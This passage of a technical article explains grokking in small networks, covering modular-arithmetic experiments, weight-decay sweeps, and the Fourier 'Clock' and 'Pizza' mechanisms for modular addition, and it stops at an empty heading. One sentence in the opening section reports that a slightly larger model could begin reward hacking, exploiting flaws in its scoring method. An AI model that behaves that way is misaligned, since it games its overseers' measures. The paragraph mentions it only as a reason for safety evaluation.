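# Grokking and discrete concept learning in neural networks

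## The claim that networks learn in jumps, and the terms needed to test it

Grokking is a late and abrupt improvement in a neural network's performance on new examples. The network first fits its training examples but keeps failing at new ones for a long time. Then, with no change in the data or the method, it begins to get nearly all of them right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, named the effect after a word that Robert Heinlein coined for the novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Their opening example is a small network learning division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. The network trained on half of the possible problems and got those almost perfectly right in under 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of success until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near the millionth.

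Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Their average error, by contrast, falls so regularly that developers use the curve to plan larger models. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers on 300 billion tokens. After an unsettled start, its error followed a power law, L(t) = k·t^(−α) + E, where t is the amount of training, E is a floor that more training cannot remove, and k and α are constants. Each doubling of training therefore removes the same fraction of the error above the floor.

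Jumps may occur only in small networks trained on well-defined problems. Large networks may also learn in jumps, but in so many small ones that averaging hides them. This second possibility is close to a general theory of learning, which we can call the discrete-learning claim: a network acquires most of what it learns as separate units, each in a sudden, all-or-nothing step. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a strong form of this claim, the quanta hypothesis, in which a network at any moment either has a given piece of knowledge or lacks it.

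The question matters in practice because people who test AI models for dangerous abilities would like some warning before one appears. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite an experiment in which making a model as little as 30% larger could bring on reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting flaws in its designers' scoring method.

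### Training, loss and accuracy

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The network that Power and colleagues used had about 400,000 of them, and large language models have billions. The weights start at random values, so the output is useless at first. Training improves them by gradient descent, which Rothschild (2026) describes in *The New Associationism*. Each training step scores the network's current output with a loss function, then makes the small change to the weights that would reduce that loss fastest. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each step.

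An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Each training step usually uses only a small batch of examples, so an epoch contains many steps. Nanda and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, so each step was one epoch. They ran 40,000 steps, which means the network trained on every example 40,000 times. In contrast, developers of language models often train on most of their text only once.

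Researchers hold back some examples as test data (Power and colleagues call theirs validation data) to find out whether the network has learned anything beyond the examples it trained on. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a small example. Suppose the training data for addition modulo 5 are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table with these three entries gets them all right but has no answer for 2 + 4. The rule for addition modulo 5 gets them all right too, and also gives the correct answer for 2 + 4, which is 1. Performance on the training data therefore can't show whether a network has memorised (behaves like the table) or generalised (behaves like the rule).

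Almost every plot in this field shows two scores, accuracy and loss, and one can change greatly while the other stays the same. Accuracy is the share of problems on which the network ranks the right answer first. Loss, in its usual form (cross-entropy), is the average over all problems of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A network that always assigns the right answer a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that assigns equal probability to 113 possible answers has a loss of about 4.7. Zhao calls accuracy a coarse instrument, and imagines a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test problem while some wrong answer always has a slightly higher probability. The model's accuracy stays at zero, while its loss drops from 4.6 to 0.8.

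Many of these experiments add weight decay to gradient descent. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of the loss keeps increasing it. With the settings Nanda and colleagues chose, each step removes a thousandth of the weight, which would halve it in about 700 steps if nothing counteracted the decay. Weight decay therefore favours solutions with small weights over those that fit the training data equally well with large ones. Power and colleagues found that it helped their networks generalise more than anything else they tried, and that it more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other interventions.

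### What is inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design used in current language models. Nanda and colleagues studied one that is about as small as a transformer gets but still has all the main parts. Its input is three tokens (two numbers and an equals sign), and its task is to add the numbers modulo 113.

The embedding is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, 128 in this network. Four attention heads then move information between positions in the string. For each position, a head computes how much weight to place on that position and each earlier one, then copies in a weighted blend of the information there. The network produces its answer at the equals sign, and without attention heads the calculation there would have no access to the two input numbers. Next, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately,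 passing its list of numbers through 512 simple units called neurons. Each neuron here outputs zero unless its input is positive, which lets the network compute things that adding and scaling alone could not. Finally, the network produces logits, one raw score for each of the 113 possible answers, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. A language model has the same parts, but with many layers of heads and neurons and a logit for every token in its vocabulary.

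These parts need not correspond to anything a person would call a skill. To connect skills to parts of a network, researchers use the idea of a circuit, a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. A circuit might use two heads out of hundreds and some scattered neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of work, traces the idea to a 2020 research programme that treated networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means deleting or blanking it out and checking whether the network loses the ability in question but keeps others. Zhao warns that a successful ablation shows only that the network needed that part under the conditions tested, since another part may compensate on other inputs.

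### Four claims in one

The claim that networks learn in jumps combines four separate claims, and people often count evidence for one as evidence for the others.

- (a) Suddenness: most of the change in an ability falls in a short stretch of training.
- (b) All-or-nothing: half-learned states are brief.
- (c) Unity: what the network acquires is one reusable computation, and a researcher can find it inside the network.
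- (d) Share: events of this kind account for most of the fall in loss.

Whether a network learns suddenly depends on how time is measured. Power and colleagues plotted their best-known run on a logarithmic axis, which gives the stretch from 100,000 steps to a million the same width as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. The climb from almost no accuracy on held-out data to almost perfect accuracy certainly comes late, but in ordinary steps it may take up as much as nine-tenths of the run. Studies also differ in what they vary. Some follow a single network through training, while others compare finished networks of different sizes. A jump between a small model and a larger one does not show that either model learned anything suddenly.

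An ability can appear suddenly without being all-or-nothing. For example, a network's accuracy might rise from 0% to 60% in a hundred steps and then stay at 60% for half of training, with the ability only partly learned.

Unity is the part of the claim that learning curves show least well. Suppose, for example, that a network learns to form plurals in 100 made-up languages, each with its own ending and each equally common in the training data. Over 10,000 steps, the probability it gives to the correct ending rises in a straight line from 5% to 95%, at nearly the same pace in every language. In each language, a single wrong ending gets the remaining probability. The network's top answer therefore becomes correct when the correct ending passes 50%, which happens in all the languages between steps 4,800 and 5,200. Test accuracy stays at zero for almost half the run, rises to 100% within about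 400 steps, and stays there.

Judged by accuracy, this case easily passes (a), but it fails (c) because the network didn't learn any single thing around step 5,000. It holds a hundred unrelated associations in different weights, and ablating one would impair one language and leave the other ninety-nine unaffected. Plotting the loss would show that this particular jump is misleading, since under 3% of the fall in loss happens in those 400 steps. But a sudden fall in loss doesn't prove unity. If the experimenter had held the learning rate near zero until step 5,000 and then raised it, the network would have learned all hundred endings together and the loss would have dropped sharply, but there would still be a hundred separate associations. To establish unity, researchers have to examine the network's internals.

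Share is a claim about quantity, so examples cannot settle it. A thousand well-documented jumps might add up to 1% of what a language model learns. To account for the whole of learning, Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens, found that each token's loss tends to drop within a limited stretch of training, and rebuilt the smooth overall curve mainly from the times of those drops. This is direct evidence on suddenness and substantial but incomplete evidence on share. It does not establish unity, because a drop in the loss on one token does not show how many changes inside the network produced it.

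### The gradual view

On the rival view, abilities improve continuously through many overlapping changes, and a visible jump usually comes from the choice of score or from an unusual experimental setting. The obvious starting point for this view is the training method. Rothschild argues that small, error-correcting adjustments are a defining feature of gradient descent, and that their success supports an old tradition in psychology of treating learning as gradual and continuous. But small changes to weights are compatible with sudden changes in what a network can do, just as a key filed one shaving at a time turns the lock only after the last shaving comes off. Both views therefore need to be tested with evidence from inside networks.

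Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network did modular addition, and concluded that its late jump in test accuracy followed a gradual strengthening of the mechanism that computes the answer. If that is right, the network in the standard example of sudden insight was developing its solution well before test accuracy showed it. Michaud and colleagues, who favour discrete units, report that when they compared language models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes rather than just one. They interpret this to mean that most predictions draw on many units, which larger models acquire one after another. A gradualist can explain the same curves without any units. Curves alone can't decide between the two views, which is another reason the test depends so heavily on unity.

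Both views may also be right in different settings. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) discusses a stepwise theory of training, in which a network stays on one plateau and then moves quickly to the next, and finds that it applies most directly early in training and in simple settings. In larger networks, the clean steps mix with noisier effects that involve many dimensions at once. Nanda has also become more cautious. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) predicted that sudden changes would occur throughout training, hidden inside smooth averages. In a review later added to that post, Nanda called grokking "fragile", since a little more or less data makes a network generalise or memorise straight away. Nanda thought grokking gave only some hints that individual circuits form suddenly, and wrote that much more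 evidence from real models was needed.

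## The first grokking experiments on modular arithmetic

The first grokking experiments used operations that combine two symbols into a third, such as addition modulo 97. The results of each operation fit in a square table, with a row for each possible first symbol and a column for each second. Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small transformer on some of the cells and tested it on the others, so the task resembled a Sudoku puzzle. They tried about a dozen operations. Most were arithmetic modulo 97, and the rest combined the 120 ways of reordering five objects, which form the group S5.

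Addition modulo 5 makes a table small enough to work by hand. Question marks stand for the nine hidden cells:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? |
| **2** | ? | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

The network trains repeatedly on the 16 visible cells, each written as an equation such as 1 + 2 = 3. Its test accuracy is the share of the nine hidden cells it gets right. If it has only memorised the visible cells, it can only guess at the hidden ones and should get about two right. A person can get all nine, even without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers, by noticing that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Row 0 lacks only a 3, so its empty cell must be 3. Column 2 lacks only a 4, so 2 + 2 = 4, which leaves row 2 lacking only a 2. The other cells can be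 filled in the same way. A network that fills in the hidden cells correctly has generalised, whatever method it uses.

The network receives each number as a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes after 2. As a result, some tasks that look different to a person are identical for the network. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of one particular number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) therefore has the same table as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The same holds for division and subtraction, and Power and colleagues found that these two tasks needed about the same amount of data.

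### How long the delay was, and what shortened it

In the best-known run, on division modulo 97, a two-layer network with four attention heads per layer trained on about 4,650 equations. It took close to a million steps to generalise, roughly a thousand times as long as it took to fit those equations. While accuracy on the equations it had not trained on stayed near chance, the loss on them rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 as the network gave the right answers less and less probability. The loss then began to fall.

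Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to show how late generalisation can begin. They switched weight decay off and allowed a million steps, while most of their other runs used a weight decay of 1 and stopped after 100,000 steps. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports runs of the original code with different weight decays, on addition modulo 97, with 40% of the table for training and several random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and other chance elements of a run). Without weight decay, some seeds needed more than 500,000 steps to generalise. With a weight decay of 1, the average was about 3,400 steps. With a weight decay of 2, it was about 1,500, and the long period of good training accuracy and poor test accuracy almost disappeared.

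Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, worked better than any other intervention that Power and colleagues compared on S5. Pulling the weights towards their starting values helped less. Adding random noise to the training steps or to the weights also helped somewhat. The networks generalised in the time allowed only when the learning rate was within a range spanning about a factor of ten.

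Small reductions in training data greatly delayed generalisation. On S5, with 25% to 30% of the table in training, removing another 1% of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, which compounds to between five and eight times as long over five such cuts. The time needed to fit the training data barely changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Long delays were typical only near the smallest training set from which a network could generalise.

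The network failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it didn't generalise within the step limit even when trained on 95% of the cells. It did learn a rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, so a table doesn't have to follow a single formula to be learnable. When the experimenters gave up to 1,000 training equations wrong answers, the networks still fitted all of them and generalised to the other cells nearly as well as before. Such a network reaches perfect training accuracy partly by applying a rule and partly by memorising exceptions, which complicates the idea that it holds one solution at a time.

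### Why there is a minimum amount of data

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explained the minimum with an even simpler network, trained on ordinary addition of small whole numbers. The network gives each number k an adjustable position E_k, adds the positions of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder MLP, which produces the answer.

Suppose the training data contain 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, which both equal 4. If the decoder never gives two different inputs the same output, it can get both right only when E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃. Getting 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 right likewise requires E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄. Adding these two equations and cancelling the common terms leaves E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃. A network that has also learned 0 + 5 will therefore get 2 + 3 right without training on it.

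With enough equations of this kind, the positions must be evenly spaced along a line, and then every sum comes out right. For the numbers 0 to 5, eight well-chosen sums out of 21 are enough. For 0 to 9, with training sums picked at random, the theory predicts a threshold of about 40% of the table, and the trained networks had about the same threshold.

The theory also predicts how long generalisation takes. Liu and colleagues assumed that the positions move so as to reduce an "effective loss". This is the average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over all pairs of training sums with equal answers, divided by the sum of the |E_k|² so that shrinking every position towards zero does not lower it. Under that assumption, the slowest-fading departure from the line shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), and the time to generalise is proportional to 1/λ. More data usually means a larger λ. Below the threshold,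 λ is usually zero, so the network never generalises. Real networks followed the predicted trend but not the exact times, which is reasonable since the theory leaves out the decoder.

Training this toy network can also end with the structure only partly formed. For the numbers 0 to 3, only three such equations exist, and any two of them imply the third. Depending on the settings and the random seed, trained networks satisfied all three, one, or none. This counts against all-or-nothing learning, though only in a model with a handful of adjustable positions.

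### A band of settings between success and memorisation

The same paper maps what happens as the settings change. Liu and colleagues sorted runs into four groups, using 90% accuracy as the pass mark and a limit of 100,000 steps:

- Comprehension: the network passes on training and test data, less than 1,000 steps apart.
- Grokking: it passes on both, but the test pass comes at least 1,000 steps later.
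- Memorisation: it passes on the training data only.
- Confusion: it passes on neither.

They then varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. A fast-learning decoder with little weight decay memorised the training data, and one with a lot of weight decay could not fit it. Grokking occurred in a range of settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorisation, and they suggested that poor tuning causes it. A transformer learning addition modulo 53 behaved similarly. Enough dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the transformer generalise in under 1,000 steps and removed the delay completely.

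The 1,000-step cutoff between comprehension and grokking is a convention. The border with memorisation is less arbitrary, although it depends on how long the network is trained. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps that border using 1,890 small transformers trained on addition modulo 23, and fits it with a curve along which learning rate times weight decay is constant. That product sets how fast the weights shrink. On this fit, a network with half the weight decay needs twice the learning rate to escape memorisation.

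In other sweeps, too, weight decay mattered most, and it could be too strong as well as too weak. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, analysed 1,120 runs. In the main set, on addition modulo 97, almost no network generalised at a weight decay below about 0.016. Between 0.1 and 2, about 90% to 100% did, and the time needed fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At 10, the attention heads all collapsed into the same pattern and the networks failed to generalise.

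Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained MLPs without attention in 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 (83%) generalised, with delays from 100 steps to more than 100,000. The shortest of these delays don't count as grokking by Liu and colleagues' definition, so the rate of grokking must be below 83%. In a fitted formula, the time to generalise is proportional to D^(−2.04) and to H^(−0.27), where D is the share of the table used for training and H is the network's width. Doubling the data cuts the time about fourfold, while doubling the width cuts it by a factor of only 1.2. The formula seems to understate the effect of data when training sets are small. It implies that going from 30% of the table to 29% increases the time by about 7%, whereas Power and colleagues measured an increase of 40% to 50% on S5. The tasks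 differ, but Kataria also tried no share below 30%, where the curve may be steepest.

### Repeating the runs

Much of the early evidence came from a few runs per setting. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. The model had only 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times. Three effects seen early in that work disappeared under better controls.

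Using more processor threads or a graphics processor made little difference to the overall share of successful runs. Over 300 seeds, 74 runs succeeded with one thread and 81 with four. Over 100 seeds, 86 succeeded on the ordinary processor and 85 on the graphics processor. More threads had seemed to cut the share from 95% to 55%, and a graphics processor from 95% to 45%. Both changes affect only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding errors. Even so, 49 of the 300 seeds and 19 of the 100 had a different outcome when only the rounding differed. Whether a particular run generalises can therefore depend on errors in the last decimal places, and Ootani argues that theories of grokking should describe the spread of outcomes over many runs.

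The other effect was that a task looked too hard for so small a network, because none of ten runs learned it from about 8% of its table. The same network learned it almost perfectly from 40% of the table. Changing the amount of data exposed this mistake, which running more seeds alone would not have done.

These results are more about whether a network generalises than how long it takes. Ootani counted a run as a success if test accuracy ever reached 70%. At this size, test accuracy followed training accuracy fairly closely, so the runs showed little of the long delay that defines grokking.

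A September follow-up makes the July study's finding about weight decay look less secure. In the July study, the share of successful runs was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. That network had first trained on ordinary text. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) fixed the predictions in advance and trained networks of about 12,000, one million and 50 million weights from scratch. On plain addition, all 12 runs succeeded at every size, both at 0.1 and at 0.3. Ootani concludes that the rise and fall belonged to the earlier set-up. The evidence on the fall is weaker than this suggests, because the new runs stopped at 0.3 and the July collapse came at 1.0. Size made a clear difference at a weight decay of 0.01, where 10 of 12 of the smallest networks succeeded and only one of 12 of the largest, perhaps because the largest needed more time than they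 had.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, studied network design using addition modulo 97, with 20% of the table in training. Five two-layer MLPs that differed only in their seed all fitted the training data by step 2,000. Four generalised after further delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not done so when the run ended at step 400,000.

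The comparison between four-layer and eight-layer MLPs does not isolate the effect of depth. None of the five four-layer networks generalised and three of the five eight-layer ones did, but the eight-layer networks were also wider and had extra connections that make deep networks easier to train. In a later experiment in the same paper, a wider four-layer MLP with a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay generalised in all five runs. Under the original settings, the weight decay had been too strong for the four-layer network even to memorise the training data.

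The effect of the activation function, the rule by which a neuron turns its input into an output, also depends on the settings. Under the gentler settings, networks with the smooth function GELU generalised about four times as fast as networks with the more common ReLU. Under the harsher settings, GELU networks failed to generalise in every run, while ReLU networks succeeded in two of five.

The comparison between transformers and MLPs remains unsettled. Manir and Rupa first found that the transformer's average delay was 1.11 times the MLP's, then revised the ratio to 1.90 after choosing the best weight decay for each. The ratio rose because the MLP's delay got shorter, while the transformer's average was 50,800 steps both times. Manir and Rupa instead attribute the change to a poor choice of weight decay for the transformer in the first comparison. The ratio could easily change again, since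 each architecture had only five runs and the transformer's standard deviation was nearly 39,000 steps.

### How far the effect extends

On this evidence, researchers can reliably produce grokking in small networks learning arithmetic tables if they choose a suitable amount of data and weight decay. The network doesn't have to be a transformer. Verma found a similar switch from memorising to generalising in MLPs and in two kinds of network that read their input in sequence, LSTMs and Mamba models. The weight decay at which the switch occurred ranged from about 0.014 for Mamba to 0.051 for the MLP, so a setting that works for one design may fail for another. The switch also occurred for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with subtraction taking the longest.

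Generalisation was not always permanent. Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 epochs, and four did not keep generalising to the end. In one long run, test accuracy fell to 46%. A plot that stops soon after the jump in test accuracy would make generalisation look more permanent than it is.

Outside arithmetic, Liu and colleagues obtained grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images that networks normally learn without this delay. They had to cut the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and start the network with unusually large weights. For the map of settings on this task, they also lowered the required test accuracy to 60%.

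## The algorithm a small transformer learns for modular addition

Accuracy curves show when a network begins to generalise, but not what it has learned. Nanda and colleagues found out what one network had learned by working backwards from its trained weights to the calculation they perform. The network was the one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113 whose parts are listed in the first section. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. They used AdamW, a common version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, with a weight decay of 1. Test accuracy approached 100% after roughly 10,000 epochs.

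### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network's method, which Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication, places the numbers around a clock face with 113 positions instead of 12. It uses several clocks at once, which differ in how far the hand moves for each unit. On the clock with frequency k, adding 1 turns the hand by k/113 of a full circle, so the number n sits at the angle w_k·n, where w_k = 2πk/113. After 113 units the hand has made exactly k full turns and is back at the start, so 150 and 37, which differ by 113, share a position.

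For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the angle for 100 is 44/113 of a turn (about 140°), ignoring whole turns, and the angle for 50 is 22/113 (about 70°). The two angles add up to 66/113 of a turn (about 210°), which is the angle for 37.

The network has no built-in operation for adding angles, so it works with coordinates. The embedding table turns each number n into cos(w_k·n) and sin(w_k·n) for several values of k. The attention heads and neurons then combine the coordinates of a and b into those of a + b. If α = w_k·a and β = w_k·b are the angles of the two inputs, this takes two identities from school trigonometry:

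cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α·cos β + cos α·sin β

The last layer gives every candidate answer c from 0 to 112 the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)). If γ = w_k·c is the candidate's angle, a third identity supplies this score:

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β)·cos γ + sin(α + β)·sin γ

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. For any given c, cos γ and sin γ are constants that the weights can store, so this step needs only scaling and adding. The network then adds the scores from all its frequencies to get the logit for c. This network's key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

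### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle, a single frequency would be enough, because only the right answer scores exactly 1. But some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so the candidate eight places from the right answer lands only 1/113 of a turn away from it. The table shows the scores for 100 + 50 if every frequency has equal weight.

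| Frequency | 37 (right answer) | 45 (8 places away) | 53 (16 places away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| **Total** | **5** | **1.40** | **2.59** |

Frequency 14 barely separates 45 from 37, but frequency 35 puts them on opposite sides of the circle. With all five frequencies, 45 scores about 1.4, while 37 scores 5. The next-highest scores are about 2.6, for 53 and 21, which are each 16 places from 37.

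The size of this gap matters because the network turns logits into probabilities. To make 37 a hundred times as probable as the next most probable answer, the network would have to multiply the five-frequency scores by about 1.9. If it used only frequency 14, it would have to multiply the scores by about 3,000. That would take large weights, which weight decay penalises.

The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that m randomly chosen frequencies put the right answer ahead of every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

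m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of a gap above 0.4. Multiplying the modulus by ten raises the requirement only from four to six. In trained networks, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks that relied on a single frequency did turn up, but rarely, and only at the edge of the settings McCracken and colleagues searched.

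### The evidence inside the network

A network could get the same answers in other ways, so the case for Fourier multiplication depends on what Nanda and colleagues found in the weights. They first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves and gives the strength of each, to the embedding table. A table of random numbers would contain all 56 possible frequencies in similar amounts. The trained table had substantial strength at only six, and the later layers significantly used five of those. Only 20 of the 12,769 possible wave components in the logits, taken across the two inputs, were large, four for each of these five key frequencies.

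Nanda and colleagues then looked for the trigonometric identities. The matrix that converts neuron outputs into logits consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder has under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each pattern's strength in the logits depends on one weighted sum of the neuron outputs, so they could check what that sum computes. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6·cos(w₁₄a)·cos(w₁₄b) and −43.6·sin(w₁₄a)·sin(w₁₄b). By the first identity, these add up to very nearly 44·cos(w₁₄(a+b)). Over all ten sums, the term that the identities predict explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

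Most individual neurons also specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing only sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group affect the logits almost entirely through waves of frequency 14.

Ablations tested whether the network needs these parts. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, but this means little in practice because the loss was already about 0.00000024. A more telling test removed only the ten directions from the neurons' output, which raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly.

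Networks from four more training runs, each with a different random seed, used the same method with three or four key frequencies each. No two of the five runs had the same set. This is expected because no frequency suits the task better than another. Since 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant modulo 113 turns any frequency into any other and leaves the addition table correct, and the network receives the numbers as unordered tokens. In a simpler network, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights.

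### Where the multiplication happens

The identities require the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b, but fixed weights can only scale and add. Attention can multiply them because the weight a head applies to the information it copies depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads formed products this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two heads had opposite attention patterns that cancelled out, so together they only amplified the embedding. The neurons must therefore supply most of the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

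*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights for a two-layer MLP that solves modular addition without attention. Each hidden neuron squares its input. A neuron with frequency k receives cos A + cos B, where A = 2πka/p + φ₁, B = 2πkb/p + φ₂, p is the modulus, and the offsets φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways. The square of cos A + cos B contains the term 2·cos A·cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Adding and squaring are therefore enough to produce cos(A + B), a wave that depends on a + b.

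The output weight from this neuron to a candidate c is another cosine, with offset φ₃. Gromov's solution requires φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The offsets then cancel in one term, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so every neuron's wave peaks at the right answer. The other terms keep random offsets and largely cancel when the network adds up many neurons. The solution is therefore approximate and becomes more accurate as the network gets wider.

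Training produces almost the same weights as the construction. In networks that Gromov trained with plain gradient descent or AdamW, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was close to zero for most neurons, and closer with AdamW. The trained offsets also cancelled the unwanted terms better than random offsets did, so the trained networks needed fewer neurons to reach the same accuracy. The construction extends to tasks such as a² + b², but Gromov did not find a matching formula for multiplication.

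Real networks usually have ReLU neurons, which pass on only positive inputs. Gromov found that the same weights work with ReLU if the network is wider, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the chance of a correct answer tends to 1 as the width grows. He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still got every answer right with x² or the absolute value |x|, but accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³. This suggests why ReLU works. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the network relies on the |x| part, which, like x², has the same value for x and −x.

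The cancellation is never quite complete. He et al. proved that in an idealised network with squaring neurons, all frequencies and evenly spread offsets, false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. When adding 100 and 50 modulo 113, such a network would give its highest score to the correct answer, 37, and its next-highest scores to 87 and 100.

### The Clock and the Pizza

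In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued that networks very similar to Nanda's use a different method. They named the method described above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. Both begin by placing the numbers on circles, but the Pizza method averages the two positions instead of adding their angles. At frequency 14, 100 and 50 sit at about 140° and 70°, and their midpoint lies inside the circle at an angle of about 105°, half the desired 210°. The network can double this angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, so the Pizza method doesn't need attention to do any multiplication.

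The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, or about 0.82 for 100 and 50. The Pizza score for a candidate is the Clock score multiplied by this distance, so every candidate scores close to zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies helps because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

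Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, a standard one and one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. In the fixed-attention network, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in that network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. So a formula can explain three-quarters of the variance and still describe the wrong method, which is a reason to be careful with the fits in this literature. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of problems right with only one circle and 91.4% with three. The standard transformer got all of them right with three.

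They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. The method switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and the switch came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

In the same paper, only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. These results are harder to fit into either explanation. The test for circularity was strict, so some of the other networks may have narrowly failed it, but in some the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work.

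Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They downloaded one of Zhong's Clock networks and one of the Pizza networks, and studied all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc that the Pizza method predicts, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result, and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

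The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokked networks in terms of Nanda's trigonometric identities. The two accounts conflict less than it seems. Nanda and colleagues fitted the outputs of neurons, which contain products of sines and cosines, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the inputs, which are plain sums. Gromov's neurons have both properties. The two accounts mainly disagree about how much of the multiplication attention does, and differences in training may explain some of this. Nanda's network was trained on 30% of the table with strong weight decay, while the newly trained networks were trained on 90% with a far weaker penalty on large weights.

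### One concept, five, or a family

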